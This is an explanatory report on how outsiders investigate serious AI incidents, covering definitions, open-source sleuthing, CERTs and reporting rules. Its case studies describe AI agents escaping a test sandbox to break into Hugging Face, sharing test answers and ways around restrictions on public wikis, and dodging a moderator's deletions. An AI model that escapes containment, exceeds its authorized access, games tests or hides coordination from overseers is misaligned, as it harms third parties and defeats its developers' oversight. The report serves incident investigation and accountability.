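# Investigating serious AI incidents from outside the AI companies

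## What an AI incident investigation is and who carries one out

An AI incident investigation tries to establish what happened, why, and who or what was responsible when an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Such investigations have existed for decades in aviation and computer security but are new in AI, where the company that built the system usually holds most of the evidence. Many of these systems are agents, which are language models that act through software tools as well as answering in text. The developer holds the transcript of each run, which records the agent's inputs, actions, tool results and written reasoning. Outsiders usually have only the traces that the agent left on other people's machines. Several events in 2026 have made it a practical question whether outsiders can work out what happened from those traces or obtain more evidence.

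### Incidents, serious incidents and near misses

In the broad sense, an AI incident is any event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses a narrower one. In its definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out, an incident requires actual harm. The "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

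- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

"Use" includes misuse, deliberate or accidental. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, including near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, does not make this distinction. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the database's scope as "harms or near harms". The same near miss can therefore be an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's definition. The broader definition is more useful to investigators because a near miss can leave the same traces as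 an accident and raises the same question about its cause.

The OECD and the European Union define a *serious* AI incident in similar terms, but their wording differs. The OECD's definition covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda add that each jurisdiction may judge seriousness differently. The EU's AI Act, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, has nearly the same list, but it counts any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if the infringement isn't serious, and it omits harm to communities. DLA Piper also notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

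American state laws use the term "critical safety incident" but differ on how sure a company must be before it reports one. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, while New York also requires one when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

### Evaluation, audit, response and reporting

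An investigation tries to find out how something went wrong. People often use the word loosely for work with a different aim, such as evaluation before release, in which a developer or an outside tester tries out a model to learn what it can do and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI describes its own tests in those terms in its technical report of 26 August 2026. An evaluation can take place when nothing has gone wrong, but it can itself go wrong and need investigating. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found model activity extending beyond the intended limits of their tests.

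An audit checks whether a company's practice meets a standard, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. Auditors can find a breach that harmed nobody, and a company that passes can still have an accident the next month. New York's legislators treated auditing and incident reporting as separate matters. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped third-party audits but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

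Incident response means stopping the harm and getting systems running again. After intruders entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, the company closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and improved its alarms, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff also reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 logged events, which is investigation, so the two overlap in practice. They can also interfere with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that when the company rebuilt a compromised internal server in early July, the rebuild wiped the messages that agents had been leaving there for one another, although responders had first preserved the old server's storage.

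Reporting means telling an authority that something has happened. In New York, a report will give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. These items don't explain why the event happened. Nor is reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing, as the European Commission has made clear, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Perset and colleagues propose 29 criteria for a common report, seven of them mandatory, but offer no specific guidance on what developers or governments should do after the event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats what follows a report as one of seven separate design choices, so a government can build a reporting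 system without providing for any follow-up.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and the research model did most of what followed. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through flaws in the software around it and searched for material that would help them pass the test.

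According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face, copied four private code repositories and obtained some private data. They also got into a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account on a storage service that OpenAI does not name. The incident also affected OpenAI's research systems, but not its customer data.

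The dates below follow OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the test reach the public internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
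| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Other accounts start the attack earlier. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* dates it from 9 to 13 July. The accounts probably define the attack differently, because by 9 July the agents had already broken into the program on Modal. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July, written before the company knew that OpenAI was involved, provides a check on when Hugging Face itself was compromised. It described an intruder moving through the company's systems "over a weekend", and 11 and 12 July were a Saturday and a Sunday.

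On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a preliminary disclosure that attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

Two regulators given the same facts could disagree about whether this counts as a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, and the test of "irreversible" disruption looks hard to meet because Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. Serious harm to property is arguable.

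### Misuse, failure and contested attribution

When Hugging Face published its statement on 16 July, it believed a hostile attacker was responsible and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model that had none. Either would have made this a case of misuse, in which a person sets an AI system to do harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an actual case of misuse in September 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. In such a case, the investigator looks for the person or sponsor behind the attack and treats the model mainly as the tool they used.

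By 21 July the Hugging Face intrusion had become a case of model failure. OpenAI's staff had started the test, but no human had directed the agents to attack another company. In such a case, the investigator then turns to how the developer trained the model, what task it had, and why nobody stopped the model.

Attribution is contested when people can see that an AI agent probably did something but cannot agree on, or cannot show, whose agent it was. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Discord group called Swarmchasers, whose members had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by September. They could read the posts, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell who was running the agents, and much of the material lacked independent confirmation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly half of the agents' accounts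 on one German programming wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anybody can pick such a name. OpenAI's acknowledgement, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates to the day after the researchers published, removed much of the doubt in that case.

### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both collect published accounts of AI incidents, but they use very different methods. The wiki case shows how much the method affects the result.

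People at the AI Incident Database review each case before it is added. The database's entry on the wiki case, *Incident 1668*, dates it to 24 May 2026, the day of the agents' first successful edit in collusion.wiki's timeline. The entry has a named editor, puts "alleged" before the list of parties, links to the researchers' evidence and records that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking". The entry is careful, but its facts come from the researchers, journalists and OpenAI, so it would repeat any error they all made.

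The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lays out the steps:

1. A news service, Event Registry, groups articles that cover the same happening.
2. Language models decide whether each group is an incident, a hazard or neither.
3. Another language model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.
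4. The system compares the new summary with existing entries and merges those that seem to match.

The OECD does not independently verify the information in the news articles. It also warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

This produced at least three entries for the German wiki incident. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the agents' takeover of the site to "spring 2024". The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts the start of the events in May 2023. Both years are wrong. A likely cause is that news stories placed the episode in "this spring", as a Reuters headline did, and the language model filled in the wrong year. An investigator who trusted either date would examine models that OpenAI was testing two or three years before the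 incident.

The third entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), has a subtler fault. Its summary attributes the attack on Hugging Face to the same agents, but the researchers who found the wiki posts believe that two distinct groups were involved. An investigation has to determine whether the groups were connected, but the software that condensed the news into this summary treated them as one.

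Entries can also become outdated. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), "no customer data was stolen". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's technical report, published five weeks later, which describes an agent downloading a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account. The monitor's software writes each summary when it adds the entry, so a summary can remain after later evidence contradicts it. The databases are still useful for finding cases and seeing which kinds of harm recur, but learning what happened in a particular case requires going back to whoever examined the evidence.

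### Who investigates, and how to compare them

Four kinds of outsider do that work. A volunteer collective, such as Swarmchasers, is a loose, largely unpaid group that relies on open sources, meaning web pages, public logs and archives that anyone can lawfully obtain. A computer emergency response team (CERT) is a standing team that receives reports of security problems, helps those affected and coordinates fixes for the organisations or people it serves. Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, passed on news of the Hugging Face incident in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). An invited investigator works with a developer's permission and on agreed terms. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI without payment and accepted that the company could redact non-public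 information. A statutory investigator is a public body with legal power to compel evidence. Alabama's attorney general used this power to subpoena OpenAI in August 2026, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

An attorney general usually aims to enforce the law, while an investigation board like aviation's exists to find causes and must publish its findings.

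These investigators can be compared on four measures: access to evidence, credibility, funding and speed. Access to evidence means which records they can see. The researchers behind collusion.wiki, for example, had the agents' posts but not their internal reasoning, which OpenAI kept. Credibility is how much reason someone with no stake has to believe the findings, and it depends on how independent the investigators are and whether anyone else can check their work. Funding covers who pays and whether the investigators can afford to take up the next case. Speed matters because people need early warnings and evidence disappears. Hugging Face went public three days after the intrusion ended, without knowing whose model was behind it. That became clear on 20 July, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found.

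## How volunteer open-source investigators work

Open-source investigators first guess where an AI system might have left public traces. They search there, save what they find and check it against other evidence, then publish the findings with the data so that readers can look for more. The investigation of the German wiki case in 2026 followed all these steps. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites between May and early July. Most were on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers, and the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

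### The guess and the search

The four began searching after the Hugging Face attack and tried several methods. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of the method that pointed them towards DseWiki. They supposed that an agent might be able to read web pages but not be allowed to post anything, and asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of software would let such an agent write anyway. Its list included "Forums, bulletin boards, early wikis". They then used a script to request examples in each category, and UseModWiki, a program more than twenty years old, came second among the wikis. DseWiki appears to run on UseModWiki or a variant of it.

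Asking a language model was a reasonable shortcut because the agents were language models too, and models trained on similar text may well produce the same obscure examples. But a list like this limits the search to the kinds of site on it.

The agents' edits were easy to spot on DseWiki because people had edited it about 20 times in ten years, and thousands of edits appeared in one month. The researchers recognised agents by their superhuman speed and their focus on the kind of technical question that AI companies set in tests, they told Seetharaman and Satter for the Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. On a busy site, the same posts would have been much harder to tell apart from human users' posts.

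### What the agents had posted

According to the report the four published on collusion.wiki, the agents were working on timed research tasks. Each task usually had five questions, with plenty of time for the first and very little for the others. The agents were supposed to look up the answers on the web but not write to it. They used the wiki to share answers and useful links with one another, and some posts described ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

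The earliest edit attempt that the researchers found on a public wiki was on 11 May, on a test site. The agents first managed to write to DseWiki on 24 May. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed and began cleaning up on 2 June. But activity jumped on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" that would last longer. The editing stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

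Reuters reported "more than 15,000 edits", fewer than the researchers' total of 18,000, partly because it counted only DseWiki and the researchers counted every site in their report. SiliconANGLE, which also counts more than 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves, puts roughly 17,000 of the edits on DseWiki and the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. That leaves a gap of about 2,000 edits between the two outlets' figures for DseWiki. Reuters got its figure from the researchers before they published, so it may come from an earlier count, or the researchers may have rounded down to be safe.

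### Saving and checking the evidence

The moderator had deleted many of the pages before the researchers arrived. The researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters. Another affected site keeps only edits over 100 characters, and a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. The group then published its own copy of the material online, with a browsing tool and a downloadable file.

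The copy will survive if the wiki's operator removes the rest of the posts, and people can read it without having their internet address publicly logged, as happens to every visitor to the wiki. The group also tried to remove all personal information, and the only human edits it kept were moderators' deletions of agents' posts. This protects the wiki's users, but anyone who doubts how the group separated agents from humans has to check the wiki itself.

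The same visitor log recorded visits from addresses related to OpenAI on 21 June, the day before the editing stopped. The researchers used these visits as part of their evidence linking the agents and their posts to the company.

Reuters made a check that the researchers could not. Its reporters had the findings before publication and spoke to two people familiar with the matter, who said that the agents were OpenAI's and that company officials had known for weeks. The reporters also asked outside academics to look at the material. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London thought that the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki amounted to hacking, but OpenAI disputed this.

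OpenAI asked to see the report before publication, and both Reuters and the researchers refused. Their refusal kept the company from preparing a rebuttal or publishing its own version first, but also from pointing out mistakes. Other investigators chose differently in the weeks that followed.

### What readers found next

The four invited other people to analyse their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database on the day of publication. Within a few hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. According to Axios, he had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases.

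By 9 September, Reuters had reviewed findings from six individuals or groups. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) describes several ways of matching a new site to the German wiki. Some investigators looked for identical strings of text posted at around the same time, or for similar usernames. Others looked for attempts to answer the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. They could also trace some posts to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

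Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. A long identical string is hard to explain by chance, but a question about cancer in Iowa might well come from a student. After 4 September, anyone could copy a name or phrase from the published data and plant it elsewhere, so a match is much stronger evidence if the site's own records show that the post is from before that date.

The investigators arrived at different counts:

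| Investigator | Sites | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, software developer | at least 10 | Sites where he found information left by agents |
| Swarmchasers, the Discord group | at least 14 | Sites with likely agent activity |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit | 18 | Previously undisclosed sites that agents used between May and July |
| Von Arx's group | 23 | Previously unreported sites with finds the group considered credible |

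The lists overlap, so adding these numbers together would count some sites more than once. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it interviewed put the total above ten. Most named the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners at two universities. Von Arx and her colleagues added ten sites to their report. She warned that every estimate was incomplete: "We have no idea how much is out there."

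Most of the finds were small. Nolan's Fortune article *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher had set up. On some text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages about the Iowa cancer task. DeGraff found that agents had used access keys that people had left exposed online to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site.

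The researchers kept the FBI find from becoming a story about a break-in at the FBI by explaining that the agents had got around restrictions on automated visitors and had not hacked a private database. They also revised their original dates, because the new sites showed activity before and after the period in the first report. Neither Axios nor Reuters reported that anyone had withdrawn a find, but this is weak evidence that the finds were sound, because hardly anyone could have disproved them. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, said it was looking into the matter, and Vanderbilt University, which runs the other, did not reply to Reuters.

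### Stronger finds later in September

Two teams published larger follow-ups later that month, and other parties confirmed important parts of both.

On 23 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues released tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently sent through a public web-security service (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026). They were fairly confident about activity from 6 March onwards, two months before the earliest incidents then known, and less confident about some activity from November 2025. They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government health website. They linked two of these attempts to the agents on the German wiki, based on shared targets, tactics and timing.

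That same day, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues think this was probably the incident they had found. They had seen no sign that the attempts succeeded, but warned that their records were incomplete. A week later, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a 48-hour inquiry into the agents' activity against the Australian government and other organisations. Using only public data, the investigators found that the agents had accessed some staging environments, which are test versions of a website or service.

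The other follow-up began on 11 September, when three people at Parse, a start-up, learned that agents from the wiki group had tried to use their product in June. While looking into how, they found public links containing pieces of the programs used against Hugging Face. They and five others collected millions of links from the period and recovered more than 80,000 of these programs, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

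Hugging Face compared the material with its own records and confirmed that it matched. This is much stronger confirmation than the September site counts got, because Hugging Face had independent evidence of what the agents had run on its machines. The company had investigated the break-in at length. It said it already had copies of the programs but had not known about this list of links, which had been publicly available on the web for more than two months.

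The team told Hugging Face about the discovery four days before publishing and OpenAI one day before. At Hugging Face's request, the team removed usernames and details of the company's systems, along with all passwords and keys. It needed to be more careful here than with the wiki, where most posts were answers to quiz-like questions.

### What OpenAI had said, and to whom

OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on 5 September. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as a research question to discuss in publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, but the wiki posts had seemed like another instance of behaviour already described in its research. It promised a framework for reporting such cases and said it was still notifying others its models had affected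 in less significant ways.

Four days later, OpenAI told Reuters that a broader review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That does not rule out smaller cases, and OpenAI did not say how many sites its agents had used. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

Congress had received only a hint of the wiki incident. Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, had asked OpenAI in August about its security incidents. The company's reply of 31 August mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, and Casar (2026) complained on 2 September that it had declined to describe or count them. The dates fit the wiki incident, but they also fit the agents' early activity on OpenAI's own servers, so a reader could not have learned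 of the wiki incident from the footnote.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI might have filed it weeks earlier or just after the story broke. The company had not said publicly when it learned of the activity, either. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into the agents' behaviour more widely and had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

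American politicians quickly took up the findings. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) relied on them in a 9 September letter to OpenAI and kept some of the researchers' caution, writing that the agents "may have attempted" to impersonate the wiki's administrators.

### Who was a volunteer

At least part of the original investigation was paid work, although Axios called the people searching for agents "volunteer researchers". Of the four people who started it, Von Arx is the chief executive of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit also known as Nightingale Collective, and Kitts worked on the report as a contractor for Nightingale. The report's byline gives no employer for Byrd, a former quantitative trader who now does AI research, or for Larsen, a co-author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, and both may have been unpaid.

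Many who joined later were volunteers in the ordinary sense. *Citizen Sleuths Expose the Rogue AI Big Tech Hid* (Charles, 2026) quotes a Washington Post description of them as mostly young people who work at small start-ups or nonprofits, or hunt for agents in their spare time. DeGraff, a 42-year-old software engineer, was unhappy about the arrangement and told the newspaper, "I should never be the one reporting any of this to anybody."

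The bigger follow-ups depended more on organisations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the urlquery findings and employs four of the nine people credited on them. Majid and colleagues work for a security company. The eight people credited on Swarm traces include staff of a start-up and several nonprofits. Volunteers found new sites quickly, but the Swarm traces team took two weeks to collect and decode its links, and that much work is hard to fit around a job.

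### What public traces could not show

Without the agents' internal reasoning, the wiki researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing. They inferred from the sudden stop and the visits the day before that OpenAI had probably intervened on 22 June.

They also could not explain why so many agents used the same forgotten wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents that happened to use it, so later agents had already learned to go there. The urlquery records fit that idea, since the methods in them grew more elaborate from November to June. Cable and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with learning during training but does not prove it. OpenAI could probably settle the question by comparing versions of the model, but nobody outside the company can do that.

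The total amount of activity is also unknown. Investigators find agents on sites that keep a public history. Majid and colleagues found that some of the agents' methods left records that were erased or inaccessible, so they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data. Investigators would not see private scans on urlquery either. The sites found so far may therefore be a poor sample of the agents' activity, with too many old wikis and too few sites that keep no public record.

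### How Bellingcat organises the same kind of work

Bellingcat, a group that the British blogger Eliot Higgins founded in 2014, has been doing open-source investigations for much longer. It became known for investigating the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine that July. It used photographs and videos posted online to trace the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, and an official international investigation reached the same conclusion in 2018.

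Volunteer open-source investigators usually start with a picture or video. They save a copy in case someone deletes the original, then try to establish where and when it was taken. They compare buildings, roads and hills with satellite images to find the place, and use shadows and weather to help work out the time. Their published articles normally show these comparisons so that readers can repeat them.

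Bellingcat has a core of paid staff and trains a wider group of volunteers. In its work on harm to civilians in Ukraine, for instance, volunteers helped locate footage, and staff researchers were responsible for the published record. This lets the group use a lot of free labour without publishing every claim a volunteer makes.

Much of this approach would suit AI incidents. The wiki researchers already saved copies and published their data as Bellingcat would. But in early September, the wider search lacked a core of paid staff. Six sets of investigators kept separate lists, and Von Arx's tally of credible finds came closest to a shared one. A few paid editors could have kept a single list, with stated criteria for adding a site and a note of who had checked it. That would also help with the errors that online crowds tend to make.

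Bellingcat's verification method is harder to copy. Bellingcat can compare a hillside in a video with a satellite image, which is independent of whoever posted the video and very difficult to fake. Agents' posts are text, which anyone can imitate, and the best independent record to compare them with is the developer's transcripts. Hugging Face could confirm the Swarm traces material only because it had been the victim and had kept records. The owner of a neglected hobby site may have no records to compare and may not answer messages, as Reuters found with several owners.

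Training volunteers is also harder. Bellingcat can test beginners on footage whose location it already knows. On 10 September there was only one acknowledged wiki to practise on, and a volunteer who learned only from that case would mostly learn to recognise agents that behaved the same way. Software can search text in bulk, which is a large advantage over video. Wiedermann-Möller used an AI agent to find new sites within hours, but someone still had to check each one.

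## How computer emergency response teams work and what they do about AI

Companies and security researchers give computer emergency response teams (CERTs) information they would be unlikely to give a volunteer on Discord. A CERT keeps a report private for a while, helps whoever can fix the problem, and then publishes a short warning. CERTs have worked this way since the late 1980s, mostly on software flaws and network attacks.

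### From the Morris worm to a worldwide network

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It kept reinfecting the same machines until many were too slow to use. The usual estimate is that it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online, but that was a rough guess. Within days, experts at several universities worked out how to stop the worm. They had more trouble telling everyone else, because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried the instructions.

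DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, responded within weeks by paying for a permanent team. It chose the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, to host the team, which is now called the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC. Its public list of flaws, the *Vulnerability Notes Database*, names CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, as its sponsor.

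Other organisations soon formed their own teams. In October 1989, another worm spread through a network that NASA used, and the teams that responded struggled to coordinate. The next year, a group of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) so that teams would know and trust one another before an emergency. FIRST now has hundreds of members around the world.

Each team serves a set of organisations or people, called its constituency. A national CERT usually serves a country's government and essential services, and often its businesses and public too. Companies run teams for their own products. Banking, healthcare and other sectors have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which pass warnings among their members. A team helps its constituency but seldom has the power to demand evidence from it.

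### One report from start to finish

A flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's free library for running AI models, shows how the procedure works. Some models come with extra code, and the library should ask users whether they trust that code before downloading it. Prasanna Dabi found that one function saved the code to the user's computer before asking. The code still could not run without permission, but it stayed on the disk even if the user refused.

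A report like this reaches CERT/CC through VINCE, an online system where the person reporting, the CERT and the software's maker can exchange private messages. The staff then triage it, deciding whether the flaw is real, how serious it is, and whether to take the case. A Software Engineering Institute report on coordinated disclosure models this as a series of states: received, valid or invalid, accepted or deferred, and eventually closed.

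CERT/CC then contacts the maker in confidence. It notified Hugging Face on 4 August, according to its *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Under coordinated disclosure, the CERT first tells whoever can fix the flaw, and tells the public later. CERT/CC normally waits at most 45 days before going public. If several companies' products have the same flaw, the CERT tries to tell them all before anyone publishes, because one company's fix can show attackers how to break into the others' products.

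CERT/CC published its advisory on 1 September without a fix or a statement from Hugging Face, which may still have been busy with the July break-in. CERT/CC described the flaw, told users how to reduce the risk and gave the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that security teams use to make sure they are discussing the same flaw.

Hugging Face released a fix on 9 September, and CERT/CC published a revised note on 24 September with the company's reply. The original note had given the wrong range of affected releases. It included some older ones that were safe and left out every affected release after 5.8.1, so people running a recent version could have concluded that they were safe. *CVE-2026-80047*, an entry from Croatia's national team, CERT.hr, repeated the wrong range.

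Hugging Face also disputed the severity. CISA had scored the flaw 7.8 out of 10, but the company argued that such a score is for flaws that let an attacker run code, that this one did not, and that it should be scored 4.3. It also rejected the advisory's suggestion that a saved file might run later by mistake, and asked for a demonstration. CERT/CC published the company's objections but kept the suggestion in its own text, and did not say who was right.

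Readers can settle much of this themselves because the library's code is public, including the fix. CERT/CC also corrects its mistakes publicly. In August 2026 it published a note on a flaw in a home router, and the database now lists that note as a retraction.

### Why companies confide in CERTs

Before coordinated disclosure, companies often treated researchers as attackers and were surprised by reports of new flaws, according to Aspen Digital, a policy programme. Disclosure through a CERT gives researchers some protection and companies time to prepare a fix. Companies also get warnings about flaws in other people's products. Staying silent doesn't keep a flaw secret for long, as Hugging Face found when CERT/CC published without its involvement.

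Teams also need a way to control how far information travels once they have shared it. A British government security centre devised the Traffic Light Protocol for this in the early 2000s, and FIRST now maintains it. The sender puts one of four labels on a message:

- **Red:** only the individual recipients may see it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organisation and with its clients, if they need to know. A stricter version excludes the clients.
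- **Green:** recipients may share it within their wider community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may see it.

The labels have no legal force of their own. Teams follow them because a team that ignores one can expect to receive less information next time. As a result, a CERT can know what happened but be unable to make it public. For example, if OpenAI had sent a CERT its agents' transcripts under an amber label, the team could have used them to help victims among its clients but could not have published them for others to check.

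The need for future reports is also why CERTs seldom assign blame. A company that expects public criticism will talk to its lawyers before it talks to the CERT. Users can also install a fix without knowing who was at fault, and a full account of an attack can help the next attacker. Advisories therefore describe the flaw in detail but include little about how the company came to make it. Other bodies, such as the US Cyber Safety Review Board, published accounts of who was to blame. The government dismissed that board's members in January 2025.

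### CERT work on AI

In 2023, the SEI added the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* gives it a broad task, to "analyze and respond to threats and security incidents" arising from advances in AI. In practice, AISIRT concentrates on AI systems that defence and national security organisations use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* reports that its sponsors are in the Defense and Homeland Security departments.

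After about six months, two of the SEI's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their lessons at a security conference. They said that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", so existing procedures were a good place to start. But they found that the complexity of AI systems makes triage and diagnosis harder, and that tools for finding flaws were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

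Most of the flaws that CERTs publish about AI are ordinary software flaws. Three of the 15 notes that CERT/CC published between 7 August and 16 September 2026 were about AI products: Transformers, another program for running language models, and an AI debugging tool. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* found a similar pattern in about 128,000 catalogue entries from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were conventional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on. The other third involved attacks on AI itself, such as manipulating a model's inputs. An AI system sorted the entries, so the percentages are approximate. They also cover only what people put in the catalogue, which may leave out most bad behaviour by models.

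AI is also adding to CERTs' conventional work. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) that by mid-2026 new catalogue entries were running more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast, towards roughly 66,000. It attributes this to AI-assisted discovery and changes in how people report flaws. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject that the CVE Program (2026) held in July. Finding flaws has also outpaced fixing them. The head of Corridor, a security company, told a House subcommittee in June that makers had fixed only 6% of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed using its Mythos model (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). With this workload, a team will find it hard to spare people for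 a long inquiry into why one model misbehaved.

### Government plans for sharing information about AI

In the last week of the Biden administration, in January 2025, CISA published a playbook that encouraged companies to voluntarily share information about AI security incidents and explained what the agency would do with it. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan that July. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues report that the administration recommended an AI-ISAC to share warnings about AI security with essential services, and told agencies to take account of AI when responding to incidents and flaws. They call these measures a positive first step but find that they fall short of a system for reporting harm from AI. An ISAC circulates threat information among its members, so it might not hear about a chatbot that had injured someone.

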